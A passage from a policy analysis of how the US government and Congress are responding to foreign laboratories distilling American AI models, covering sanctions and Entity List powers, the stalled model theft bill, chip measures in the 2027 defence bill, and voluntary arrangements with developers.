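The United States has imposed one set of sanctions over stolen AI secrets, more than four years after Ding began copying Google's files. By then anyone could read the trial evidence, so officials did not have to ask the public or foreign governments to trust them. But a laboratory that distills an American model today could release several models of its own in four years.

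Officials can add a company to the Entity List for distillation without a court verdict, because a listing requires only reasonable cause. Bessent suggested a stricter test in July, when he spoke of campaigns that cross into intellectual property theft. If the administration means that literally, its easiest power to use would depend on whether a model's answers can be a trade secret, which is the legal question it is least likely to win. It could avoid this problem by threatening to list companies for using false identities to get around a ban.

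Keeping the evidence secret prevents distillers from learning how investigators trace them. But China's government has responded to the accusations mainly by pointing to the lack of public proof, and a penalty based on classified evidence would let it keep doing so. Allies would also have less reason to cooperate, and their help matters because many resellers operate from places like Singapore, where American police have no authority.

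The independent check that Fedasiuk proposed, or Maldonado's published summary of the evidence, would help here. Either would take some weeks, a short delay compared with the seven months since NSTM-4.

### The model theft bill and the defence bill

Huizenga's model theft bill had the support of John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China, and the Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously within a week. The bill then seems to have stalled, as no vote in the full House had been reported by 8 December.

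The lack of a matching Senate bill, known as a companion, is a more likely explanation than cost, since the Congressional Budget Office expected the House bill to have almost no effect on the deficit. A companion helps a House bill move because the Senate can start work on it separately. The bill-tracking service LegiPlex showed no companion in June. That month, FDD Action published a list of bills it wanted Congress to pass, which gave Senate bill numbers for three bills on chips but none for the model theft bill.

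FDD Action hoped to get all of them into the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual bill that sets military policy. Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century, so lawmakers often attach measures that might never get a vote of their own. Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* that by July lawmakers had moved to include three measures on chips, over Beijing's objections. The bill then stalled until after the November elections.

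Democrats used the delay to press Trump during Xi's visit in September. Senate Minority Leader Chuck Schumer accused him of having "negotiated away our export controls", and Senator Elizabeth Warren said Congress should set AI export policy by law instead of leaving it to talks with China. A White House spokesman replied that the administration had "the most rigorous export control regime in modern history", according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). Industry groups lobbied against the chip measures. One, whose members include OpenAI, Google and Nvidia, argued that requiring companies to track their chips would make foreign customers distrust American technology.

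Faisal (2026) reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Banking Committee, removed the last obstacle to the three bills by agreeing to them on 3 December. Anthropic had complained to Scott about distillation in June, but these bills concerned chips. They had also gained momentum from revelations about Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a former Megaspeed executive whom US officials accuse of links to Chinese intelligence. China denies the accusation.

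A senior House Republican released the compromise text of the defense bill on 8 December, and the House was expected to vote on it within days. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) describes the bill's chip measures and mentions no provision on distillation. The text runs to more than 4,000 pages, so it could contain one that the article doesn't mention. The *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (US House of Representatives, 2026) has nine divisions, and a smaller provision could be in the one for the intelligence agencies or the one for "other matters".

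| Bill | What it would do | Last reported step |
|---|---|---|
| Model theft bill | Identify and penalize foreign distillers | House committee approved it on 22 April |
| AI Cyber Defense Act | Have NIST write voluntary guidance against distillation | Sponsors presented it in October |
| FRONTIER Act | Make developers report stolen weights | Sponsors introduced it in July |
| AI Overwatch Act | Give Congress power over exports of advanced chips | In the defence bill |
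| Chip Security Act | Make companies track their chips | In the defence bill |
| MATCH Act | Press allies to restrict chipmaking equipment | In the defence bill, in a softer form |

Chris McGuire, who served on the National Security Council under President Biden, told Reuters that the defence bill would ban exports of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for 18 months. It would also require the Commerce Department to issue a licensing rule for remote access to AI chips. BIS had already issued such a rule in November.

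Congress is about to limit what a president can trade away on chips, while leaving distillation to the president's judgment. Even the model theft bill would leave the choice of sanctions to the president. Lawmakers may find chips easier to legislate on because an inspector can count a shipment and look up its destination, whereas officials have to link thousands of false names to one company to punish a distiller.

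### Voluntary arrangements with American developers

The administration has responded to copying mainly by working with American companies that choose to take part. In NSTM-4, it offered them intelligence and help. Trump added the partnerships in NSPM-11 in June, the same week as an executive order on frontier AI that was also voluntary, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China*. In August, Tucker (2026) reported in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that officials were working with companies on secret safety measures and that lawmakers had criticized the administration's AI strategy as "ad-hoc".

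This approach avoids most of the problems that made officials hesitate over penalties. When Anthropic closes a suspicious account, it does not have to prove its case in public, China has little reason to retaliate against the United States, and Americans can keep using Kimi.

The drawback of a voluntary arrangement is that a laboratory caught distilling loses only its accounts. The arrangement also depends on each company's willingness to spend money and turn away customers. The administration has given American developers orders when it saw an immediate need. In NSPM-11, Trump barred companies from disabling, without the government's approval, AI systems that the military depends on, and the Commerce Department's June order to Anthropic was also compulsory. But the administration has not required developers to check customers' identities or meet a standard for resisting distillation.

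The October bill on NIST guidance, sponsored by Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, and George Whitesides, a California Democrat, follows the same voluntary approach. According to Johnson, their AI Cyber Defense Act would have NIST develop standards and best practices for stopping distillation by entities from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. NIST would first have to define a distillation attack and distinguish it from normal sharing among developers of open models. That definition could be the bill's most useful result, because the administration has never said exactly where legitimate distillation ends. Engineers and outside researchers could comment on the definition before anyone attached penalties to it.

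Harrigan told Johnson that China may be choosing to stay six to twelve months behind while American companies pay for the expensive research. In this scenario, Chinese developers distill the results for 5 to 10 percent of the cost, wait for the American market to falter, and then spend the savings on overtaking it. Distillation could plausibly save that much for particular skills. The plan to overtake is more doubtful, because a company that had relied on copying would need its own research ability once it had nobody left to copy. Harrigan offered no evidence that Chinese companies or officials have such a plan.

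Whitesides argued more modestly that each month of delay for China gives Americans another month to build safeguards. Voluntary guidance could plausibly provide some of that delay, but like the NIST framework that IAPS proposed in March, it would mostly help smaller providers and carry no penalty.
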